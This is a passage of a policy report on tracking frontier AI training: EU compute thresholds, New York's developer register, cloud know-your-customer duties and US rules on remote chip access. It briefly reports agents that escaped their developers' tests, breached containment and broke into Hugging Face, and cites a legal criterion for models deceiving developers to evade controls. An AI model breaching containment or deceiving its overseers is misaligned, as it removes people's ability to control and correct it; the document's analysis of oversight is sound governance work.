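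For Llama 3.1 405B, the one-third limit is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to improve it without reaching the limit, even though that is more than the threshold for an entirely new model. The Commission chose a relative limit because a given amount of extra data takes more computation on a larger model. It said that few modifications would reach the limit in 2025 but expected the number to grow. The limit is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that a smaller modification had changed the model significantly.

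### How many models are above the line

Outside counts are rough because many developers no longer publish their training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute from public information, had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. It found that developers announced about two a month during 2024. At that pace, the total would have passed 60 by December 2026. In May 2026, the website Tech Jack Solutions credited Epoch with a count of only 12 "current" models. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the later one excludes models that developers have replaced.

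Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 with more than 10^26 (90 per cent confidence intervals). They expect each year to add more models than the last. For a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, their median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

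The difference matters because the regulator is small. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). At the top of the forecast, that would be eight or nine models per person. A moving threshold would also fit the Act's definition of systemic risk, which refers to the most advanced models at the time.

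But a moving threshold is harder to obey, because a developer would have to know the size of its rivals' largest training runs. The Commission could announce a new figure from time to time, but it would need reliable notifications to calculate it. And if a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP can help someone make a biological weapon, it can still do so after the threshold rises above that figure.

A moving threshold suits a government that wants to supervise only the few most advanced models. A government that wants to know who could build a system of a given capability needs a threshold that stays fixed, or falls as training becomes more efficient. It could use both, with a low fixed threshold for notification, which costs a developer very little, and a higher moving one for the expensive duties. The AI Act uses the same threshold for both, so if the Commission raises it to reduce its workload,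 developers no longer have to notify it of the smaller models.

Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, which does not require a full new law but can be blocked by the European Parliament or the member states' governments. The Commission can take account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware, and it can add other measures, such as benchmarks. Unlike the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, this one can go down as well as up.

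### Compute as a measure of danger

The objection that compute is a poor guide to danger applies to the European threshold too. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* points out that an efficient model below the threshold may be more dangerous than a wasteful one just above it. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. The European Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

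Heim and Koessler (2024) reply in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute should serve only as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny. The AI Act partly works this way. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has an incentive to contest the classification and can do so. The reply is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because developers don't have to notify the Commission about them. The Commission can still designate such a model, but only if it learns about the model some other way.

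Training one model on another's output widens this gap. Suppose a developer trains a parent model with one trillion parameters and keeps it in-house. It uses the parent to generate one trillion tokens of training data, which takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP at two operations per parameter per token. It then trains a model with 100 billion parameters on five trillion tokens, including the generated ones, which takes another 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller model's total is about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold, however much compute went into training the parent. The Commission might answer that the parent is also on the market, since its guidelines cover internal use that is essential to a product sold to others. A court would have to decide whether that includes generating training data for another model.

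A developer can estimate compute before training starts, whereas capability tests require a model to test. The size of a planned run is the most practical early signal available to a government that wants the chance to stop it. Compute is a much weaker basis for deciding how dangerous the finished model is.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the Commission could not punish a company that failed to notify, but it expected anyone who was training or planning a systemic-risk model in August 2025 to notify within two weeks. It is unclear how many did or whether the Commission has published its list, and reports on the first months of enforcement mention neither. Models already on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply, so the list might have gaps even if the Commission keeps it diligently. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*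 (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Commission would not comment on which versions of models were available in the EU.

The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and order a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Using these powers against American companies may provoke a political backlash. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced a large fine on Google under a different law.

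The first formal requests for information went out in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in an interview reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. The United States has no comparable way to question those Chinese developers.

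On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the agents that had escaped from their tests. It asked for every instance in which a model had breached containment, and whether any had affected the EU, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had already reported incidents, as the Act requires. But Virkkunen said that the Commission still had no overall view and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If the Commission could miss incidents that made headlines, it could also miss a training run that received no publicity.

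The Commission has some ways to check what companies tell it. It is building secure facilities to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A 60-member scientific panel advises on classification, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. Mätzler mentions a new channel for whistleblowers, which may be the best chance of finding a model that its developer has concealed, since employees know about a training run long before outsiders can test the model.

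### What a notification leaves out

The largest omission is that a developer does not have to say how many chips it owns or rents, or where they are. If it uses the hardware method, its description may show how many chips it expects to use for one run, but it can avoid this by choosing the architecture method. The Commission can also request technical documentation that covers training time and energy use. An official could use this to calculate, for example, that a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP over 80 days needed about 14,000 H100s at 40 per cent of peak. However, the developer may have far more chips now than it used for that run. A cloud company with no models of its own does not have to notify the Commission, even if it has 100,000 H100s.

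The duty also depends on whether a model is meant for the European market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release. A company that intends to sell a model in Europe should notify before training it, but one that plans to keep the model for its own research has a good argument that it need not notify. The 2026 incidents raised the question of when this exclusion ends. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. In that case, the rules would apply only after the model had been trained.

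Notifications would also not help anyone track a pause. The Commission treats everything a developer builds on one pre-training run as the same model, including later rounds of reinforcement learning. Once OpenAI has notified the Commission of a model, it can stop and restart that work, as it did in autumn 2026, without sending a new notification.

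## New York's register of large frontier developers

From 1 January 2027, New York State will require the largest AI developers to be on an official register before they build, release or run their most powerful models there. It will list companies, whereas the EU's notification duty covers individual models. The register is part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which otherwise deals mostly with safety plans and incident reports.

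Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the whole article that the first version had added to the state's General Business Law. The new article includes Section 1428, which sets up the register.

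### What a developer must file

Under section 1428 (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026), no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in New York, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the register's costs. The section gives officials no power to reject a complete statement, so it creates a registration system rather than a licensing one.

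The statement must contain:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York State
- its main owners
- a first, second and third contact for questions from the government

The ownership rules depend on whether the company's shares trade publicly. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, it must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 per cent or more, or did in the previous five years. A beneficial owner is the person or entity that really holds the stake, even if the shares are in another name. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50 per cent or more, and most public companies have no such owner. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta but owns far less than half of its shares, so he would probably not appear. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly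 preparing to go public, which would remove most of the ownership information from their entries too.

A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the reported information changes materially. A new training run does not require early renewal, because the statement does not have to include information about training.

The developers on the register pay for the office that runs it, in "pro rata" shares. The section gives no formula for them. If the office cost $5 million a year and ten companies split that equally, each would pay $500,000. If only five had registered, each would pay $1 million. Registered companies therefore have a small financial reason to point out those that haven't registered.

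The penalty for failing to file, or for leaving false information uncorrected, is $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, plus any unpaid share of the costs. A training run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100s takes about 29 days, or 69 million chip-hours, and would cost roughly $140 million to $210 million at a rental price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour. A developer that stayed unregistered throughout the run would risk a penalty of $29,000, which would add about 0.02 per cent to the cost. The Act also applies the penalty to anyone with a "large frontier model", a term it never defines.

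The state's Attorney General may have stronger options. If a large developer fails to submit a document the Act requires, which arguably includes the disclosure statement, she can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A separate New York law lets her ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law. She might be able to use it against a company that kept training without registering, though no court has considered this use.

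The office must also publish a list of the developers that have filed. It may not publish their contact details, but the section does not forbid it from naming their owners.

### The tests of computing and revenue

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a company to register only if it is both a frontier developer and a large one.

A frontier developer is a person or organisation that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun training one and intends to use that much. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A developer therefore has to file before a run crosses the threshold, but a company that has bought 100,000 H100s and is still planning its first run does not have to file. A company that modifies someone else's model qualifies only if it uses more than 10^26 operations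 itself.

A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would meet the test through its parent's revenue even if it sold nothing. If a rich company held a minority stake in a start-up without controlling it, only the start-up's own revenue would count.

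California uses the same two figures. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 instead covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Anyone who completed a run of 10^26 operations at the rental prices above would have met that test. Spending was a much better indicator of who can train a large model, but New York dropped the test when it aligned its law with California's.

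### Who does not have to register

The revenue test leaves out well-funded companies with little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had reportedly raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without offering a product. Such a company could pay for many training runs of 10^26 operations without having to register. The test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a developer whose revenue rose from $100 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027 would not have to file until January 2028.

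Under the Act, these smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about a model when they release it and report critical safety incidents. But the $1 million and $3 million penalties apply only to large developers, so it is unclear what would happen to a smaller one that failed to do so.

The Act does not cover government laboratories, because it applies only to a "person", which it defines as an individual, a company or some other non-governmental body. A military programme that trained its own model would not have to register, although a private contractor that trained one for the military might. The Act also exempts Empire AI, a state-supported research consortium, and academic research at New York's accredited colleges and universities.

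A foreign developer must register if it meets both tests and its model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A Chinese company with enough revenue would have to register if it offered a large model to New Yorkers over the internet, though the state might struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the United States. The Act applies only to models with some connection to New York, so it does not cover a foreign company, or one in Texas, that trains a model at home and keeps it there.

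State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill in late October that would close part of the revenue gap. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), the bill would cover frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years, with or without a product. This definition is more useful than the one in the federal FRONTIER Act, which requires revenue as well as spending. But a small, secretive developer could still complete a run or two of 10^26 operations for much less than $1 billion.

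### The portal and the enforcement unit

The state opened an online portal for registration on 10 November 2026, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new part of the Department of Financial Services, runs it. The state can act against companies that do not register, but a spokesperson would not explain how, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

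Besides their disclosure statements, large developers must send DIGIT a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another schedule DIGIT agrees to. The department's guidance requires quarterly summaries within 30 days of the end of the quarter, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, so a summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by 30 April. The summaries are confidential, though DIGIT may pass them to other government bodies. Unlike the European notifications, they could give officials an early sign that a company has a powerful model it keeps for its own research.

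Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of establishing, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred. Under the narrow definition, an incident counts if it causes death or injury in certain ways, or if a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning that more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured or damage exceeds $1 billion. It also counts if, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably have qualified only under the deception criterion, if at all.

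DIGIT is still small. It announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, in September and planned to add others over the following months, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Staff from elsewhere in the department were already working on the law. A new research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million, will help DIGIT review companies' safety plans and independently evaluate advanced AI systems.

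Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit on 17 November to lead enforcement of the Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that she was still looking for lawyers to staff it later that month. In September her office had urged AI industry workers to report dangerous or illegal activity. Such reports may matter more than the portal for finding unregistered developers, because section 1428 does not require DIGIT to look for those developers.

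### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments. The law also protects whistleblowers, but it does not create a register. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

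Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar requirements and adds independent audits of developers' compliance. Neither Infobae nor The Paypers mentions a register among the law's provisions. An auditor with access to a company's internal records may still learn more about its model training than a New York official who has only the disclosure statement.

The case for New York's register is weaker because large developers in both New York and California must publish their frameworks on their websites. Anyone can list the companies that have done so, and that list should contain nearly the same names as the register. The register also identifies the owners of private companies and provides contacts, and the law bans large developers from operating without an entry.

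### A register of models

A register could record much more than New York's does. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments keep registries of frontier models, listing each model's architecture, size, training data and training compute.

Together, these details would let an official check a developer's figures. Suppose a developer registers a model with 1.2 trillion parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens. If the model uses every parameter for every token, the usual formula gives:

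6 × (1.2 × 10^12) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP

But many large models use a "mixture of experts" architecture, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. If this model used 100 billion parameters per token, the total would be about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a twelfth as much. An official would therefore need to know the architecture, as well as the model's size and the amount of training data, to tell whether the model was above New York's threshold. New York's form does not cover any of these details.

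With a model registry, a law could also forbid businesses to use unregistered models. A developer that wanted business customers would then have to register its models, even if the fine for not registering were small. The ban would not affect a developer that kept its model to itself. But a detailed registry would contain valuable trade secrets, whereas New York's form contains very little that a competitor or a foreign spy would want.

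Even a complete registry of models would not show how much hardware a developer has left for its next run. New York's law leaves most of that unknown too:

| What a regulator would want to know | What New York requires large developers to provide |
|---|---|
| Who trains models above 10^26 operations | Names and addresses |
| Who owns them | Owners of 5% or more if private, 50% or more if public |
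| What risks their unreleased models pose | Quarterly summaries of any internal risk assessments |
| How many AI chips they own or rent | Nothing |
| Where their data centres are | Nothing, unless a site counts as one of their New York offices |
| Which training runs they plan, start or pause | Nothing |

### Whether so small a register is useful

A critic could argue that the register is a formality, and that a government that wanted to pause AI development would learn little from it beyond what the press already reports. The published list will probably be short and consist almost entirely of famous companies. A fine of $1,000 a day would do little to deter a developer that wants to hide, and nobody is required to check the filings against electricity use or chip sales.

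This is a largely fair description of what the form collects now. But a large developer that trained a frontier model in New York without registering would be breaking the law even before it caused any harm. Names and addresses also raise fewer legal objections than the test results and training plans required under Biden's repealed order. And New York now has an office, funded by the developers, whose staff will learn which companies are covered and whom to call.

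Supporters expected the law to be expanded. Alex Bores, who sponsored it in the Assembly, said it "sets the stage for greater disclosure, learning, and legislative action" (EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*). From 2028, DIGIT must report every year on critical incidents and on any changes it recommends to the law.

DIGIT may be able to ask for more information without new legislation. Section 1428 requires the disclosure statement to contain "all the information required by the office", then lists the names, addresses, owners and contacts. DIGIT could read this as permission to ask how many chips a developer uses and where they are. A company could reply that the legislature would have listed something so sensitive if it had meant to include it. It could also point out that the Act exempts incident reports and risk summaries from the state's freedom-of-information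 law but does not mention disclosure statements, so the company would have to rely on the general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets, to keep its chip locations confidential.

The new bill would let DIGIT limit the computing power that developers use for training and automated AI research when this is necessary to reduce catastrophic risks, according to StateScoop. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reported that violators could be fined up to $1 million a day, or $3 million a day for repeat offenders. Before setting a limit, DIGIT would need to know how much computing power each developer was already using. To enforce it, DIGIT would also need to know about chips rented from cloud companies, which do not have to register unless they are large frontier developers themselves.

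## Cloud companies that must know their customers

A developer can train a frontier model without owning any AI chips. OpenAI has rented much of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and other companies, and Anthropic has relied heavily on Amazon and Google. The cloud company can link such a developer to the machines it uses, because it assigns machines to each customer and bills for them. A register of developers or a list of chip owners would not show that link.

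### A duty borrowed from banking

Banks must verify their customers' identities and report suspicious activity to the authorities. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the United States place a similar duty on cloud companies. The government would set a threshold of computing power high enough to exclude ordinary customers. Providers would verify the identity of any customer above it, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim wanted officials to adjust the threshold as frontier training changed. They also wanted other countries to adopt the same checks, since customers could otherwise avoid them by renting abroad.

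Rented computing power is in one way easier for a government to limit than exported chips, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while a chip is hard to get back after it has left the country.

Heim, Tim Fist, Egan and colleagues developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which gives cloud providers four roles:

- securing AI models and the machines they run on against theft and attack
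- keeping records that show officials who is using large amounts of computing power
- verifying what customers say about their own activities
- enforcing the rules by limiting or ending service to customers who break them

Cloud providers' role in verification matters most for a pause. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had stopped training its most capable models, its cloud providers held records that could help check the claim and that OpenAI could not edit. But cloud providers can have a financial interest in the developers they would be checking. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, so a government would probably want the right to inspect the providers' records itself.

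### What a provider can see

A provider can learn a good deal about a customer's training without reading the customer's data. The invoice shows the type and number of chips, where they are and how long the customer had them, which is enough to calculate the most training the customer could have done. If a company rented 20,000 H100s for 60 days, the chips would perform about 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP at full speed, slightly more than the 10^26 threshold in New York's law, but only 4.1 × 10^25 at 40 per cent of peak. The provider could tell from the invoice that the customer had not gone far past the threshold, but not whether it had come close.

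Cloud providers can often use hardware measurements to tell whether a customer is training a model or using one to answer the public's questions, without seeing the model or the data. Providers commonly monitor power draw, temperature and network traffic to keep their machines working, and some also record how busy each chip is. In an ordinary training run, thousands of chips work in step and exchange results at regular intervals, with little traffic to the outside world. Chips that answer questions work in smaller groups, and their load rises and falls with the time of day. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because much of it resembles answering questions.

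Some customers rent whole servers and install their own software, so the provider may see little beyond power and network traffic. Others encrypt their work even while the chip is processing it. In both cases, the provider still knows how many chips the customer rents and how many hours it bills for.

Splitting a run between providers is a more serious problem. A developer could train for a month with one cloud company, then copy the weights to another and finish there. Each company would see only its half of the run, and both halves might be below the threshold. Only an authority that received reports from both companies could add the halves together, and it would have to recognise that both customers were the same developer, even if the developer had used a different subsidiary for each.

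### The identification rule proposed in 2024

The first American attempt to impose such checks was a response to foreign hackers, who had been renting American servers to attack American targets. On 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended, Trump signed Executive Order 13984, directing the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Biden's 2023 AI order added a duty to report foreign customers who trained powerful models. On 29 January 2024, BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed a rule covering both requirements.

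Under the proposal, cloud companies would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses, and identify the people who actually owned the account. They would also have had to require their foreign resellers to do the same. If a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the cloud company would have had 15 days to report it, giving the estimated number of operations and the expected start and end dates. Biden's order set the interim threshold for such models at 10^26 operations on a very large cluster.

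The rule would have required more information about foreign developers' training runs than any other American scheme. But the identity checks had no minimum size, so they would have applied to a small foreign business with a website as well as to an AI company. Egan and Heim had suggested the opposite. The lack of a minimum gave cloud companies good reason to complain about the cost and about losing customers to foreign rivals. The rule would also have provided no information about American developers, who were supposed to report their own training under the same order.

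BIS had not finished the rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025, and does not appear to have finished it since. Trump revoked Biden's order, and with it the instruction to collect reports on AI training. His own 2021 order was separate, so the Commerce Department could still require identity checks.

### Renting what one may not buy

By then Chinese companies had found a way around American limits on chip exports. They could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but it appeared they could rent them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), as companies there built data centres to serve Chinese customers.

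BIS responded on 16 November 2026 with an interim final rule, which binds companies while the agency is still collecting comments. The rule took effect on 19 November and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI" throughout, as a recent executive order requires.

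The rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to any foreign data centre that the sender knows is supplying more than a set amount of computing power to companies from Macau or countries under American arms embargoes. These include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 of them. BIS will decide each application on its merits, but applies a presumption of refusal to most direct sales to the same companies.

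A data centre may also need a licence long after it has bought its chips. Suppose one in Kuala Lumpur buys 2,000 H100s to serve a Japanese bank and later rents 800 of them to a company from Shanghai. No chip has moved, but BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", an export-law term that normally means passing goods from one party to another within a foreign country. The data centre must therefore get a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. The foreign data centres of American cloud companies are not exempt, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes.

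The rule requires the supplier to tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power the customer gets and what checks the supplier has made. It exempts computing power used only for software that recommends products or content, such as the next video in an app. The exemption does not cover systems that generate anything new.

### A limit of about 750 H100s

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). BIS already used TPP to decide which chips need an export licence. It combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

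TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × length of each number, in bits

An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. In 8-bit format it is twice as fast, but the numbers are half as long, so the TPP is the same. TPP therefore avoids the ambiguity in Biden's order about number formats. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the highest value counts.

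A data centre needs 758 H100s, or about 95 standard servers, to exceed the limit of 12,000,000, since each chip counts for 15,832. According to the National Law Review, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips or 223 B300s would also exceed it.

TPP measures how fast the machines are, not the total computation they perform, so the limit has no exact equivalent in FLOP. But 757 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak would take almost 13 months to reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The limit is low enough to cover any foreign data centre that rents a Chinese company enough machines to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

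It is less clear whether a data centre has to add together the computing power its Chinese customers use. WilmerHale describes the limit as applying to the combined access of all companies covered by the rule, so eight unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would exceed it. Katten describes the limit as applying to one company, and advises operators to track the computing power they allocate to each group of related customers. On that reading, the same eight customers would not need a licence.

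### Linked sites and hidden owners

BIS anticipated that operators might stay below the limit by spreading chips over several buildings. The rule therefore counts "linked data centers" as one if they share computing resources and workloads as a single system, even if the link is only digital. An operator that rented a Chinese company 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 in Bangkok would exceed the limit if it ran them as a single pool, but not if the sites were separate. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the machines that serve Chinese customers apart from the rest.

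The other is to rent through a company based somewhere else. The rule depends on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it also covers customers with no Chinese parent if they train models for a Chinese company, help it to train them, or supply it with models. The operator of a data centre in Dubai would therefore have to ask a French customer who owns it and what it plans to do with a model.

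A company that has deliberately hidden its owners may still pass these checks. Banks have had know-your-customer duties for decades, and criminals still open accounts through shell companies. But a large training cluster is harder to disguise than a bank account. A newly formed company that wants 5,000 H100s for six months would need more than $40 million at the rental prices of $2 to $3 per chip-hour used earlier, and a provider has good reason to ask where the money comes from.

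### Who keeps the records

A seller needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" that its chips are going to a data centre above the limit, which in export law includes being aware that this is highly probable. Requiring knowledge could tempt sellers not to ask, so BIS expects them to obtain information about the data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone from the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS will presume that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

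This makes Nvidia, or a company that builds servers with its chips, partly responsible for checking customers it has never met. It also gives data centres a strong reason to cooperate, because one that refuses to answer questions may be unable to buy more chips. That pressure is probably more effective than a fine, although export law also allows civil penalties that can reach twice the value of the transaction, and up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations.

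But the companies keep most of the records. Sellers must be able to show them to BIS but do not have to send them routinely. If BIS asked all the large sellers for their files, it could work out which foreign data centres serve customers with Chinese owners. It would learn much less about other customers, because a data centre can satisfy the check by showing that none of its customers has links to the listed countries.

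Data centres that were already above the limit before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS should therefore receive many applications in a short time, which would give it a first inventory of the large data centres renting to Chinese companies, or at least of those willing to identify themselves. But WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specify which existing prohibition these licences would lift, so an operator that doubts it needs one may wait.

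### Monthly reports from five countries

The rule also requires a licence for shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because BIS believes that chips sent there are more likely than normal to end up with someone not allowed to have them. If the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, the supplier doesn't need a licence but must report the shipment.

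These reports are the most useful part of the rule for monitoring. According to a summary in the National Law Review (2026), they must name the parties, their ultimate parents, the final destination and any other end users, and list the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. They are due on the first business day of the following month, so the first were due on 1 December 2026.

If an American cloud company shipped 1,000 servers to Malaysia in January, BIS would know by the beginning of February that the company had 8,000 more H100s there, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations within a year. BIS could add up each company's shipments over time, but the total would not include chips that arrived before November 2026. It also would not show who was renting the chips, because a cloud company's customers do not necessarily count as end users of the hardware.

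### What Washington can learn

The rule would reveal very different amounts about different owners and renters of the same hardware:

| Who has 100,000 H100s | What BIS would receive |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company renting them in Malaysia | A licence application, if the data centre complies |
| A Chinese company renting them in Virginia | Nothing |
| An American developer renting them in Texas | Nothing |
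| An American cloud company installing them in Malaysia | Monthly reports on the shipments |
| A French developer buying them for its own use in France | Nothing routine, though the seller should have checked who would use them |

The second row is perhaps the most surprising. The rule restricts exports and transfers abroad, and chips in an American data centre have not been exported, so the National Law Review concludes that it does not cover computing power rented from inside the United States. The rule proposed in January 2024 would cover those customers. Finalising it, with a threshold to exempt small customers, would close the gap.

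The rule leaves out American developers because BIS wrote it to keep computing power from adversaries, not to find out who can train large models. Under an international limit, other countries would most want to know about these developers. China, for example, could not check whether OpenAI had paused by using a list of the machines that Chinese companies rent.

The rule also provides no information about Chinese developers that train at home on Chinese or smuggled chips, and it may increase the number of such developers. If BIS refuses most licences, Chinese companies will have to stop renting abroad or hide it better, and some will buy more Chinese chips. The refusals might slow them down, but the United States could no longer learn about their computing by asking, for example, a Malaysian data centre. A government that mainly wanted information would grant most of the licences and attach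 reporting conditions to them.

Those conditions would have to require regular reports on when the customer was training a model, because a licence application describes only the machines the customer will have.

### Whether the agency has the authority

The rule rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the government control exports of goods, software and technology. A company that rents out a chip sends the customer none of these. BIS said in earlier guidance, quoted by WilmerHale, that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

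BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the 2018 law to remote access through cloud services. Critics can reasonably ask why the agency wanted a new power if it already had one. The bill attracted support from both parties but has not become law. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

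The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can defend the rule by arguing that it is still regulating chips. Export law has long let the agency refuse a sale because of what the buyer will do with the goods, such as build missiles. Refusing to sell chips to a data centre that will let a Chinese company use them is not very different, and BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". This argument seems strong for new sales, but it is weaker for a data centre that bought its chips in 2024 without any such condition and has since taken on a new customer, because the supposed transfer consists of giving that customer a password.

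A 2023 rule already required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" based in China. BIS now says that this always covered chips in other countries if a Chinese company bought them or used more than half of the data centre's computing power. A data centre with 1,000 H100s that rented 600 to a Chinese company would be below the new limit but would have needed a licence under BIS's reading of the old rule. BIS advises companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier data centres "contestable", and a news report republished as Head Topics' *US tightens AI chip export rules* stated that renting to Chinese companies from abroad had not been illegal.

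The courts may not settle this for a long time. The 2018 law exempts export controls from the usual procedure for challenging agency decisions, so a company would probably have to argue that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers, or wait to be punished and then defend itself. Most large cloud companies also depend on BIS for other licences. Congress could end the uncertainty by passing the bill. A government that hoped to build international monitoring on these powers would be unwise to leave them in doubt.

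### Objections from data centres and their governments

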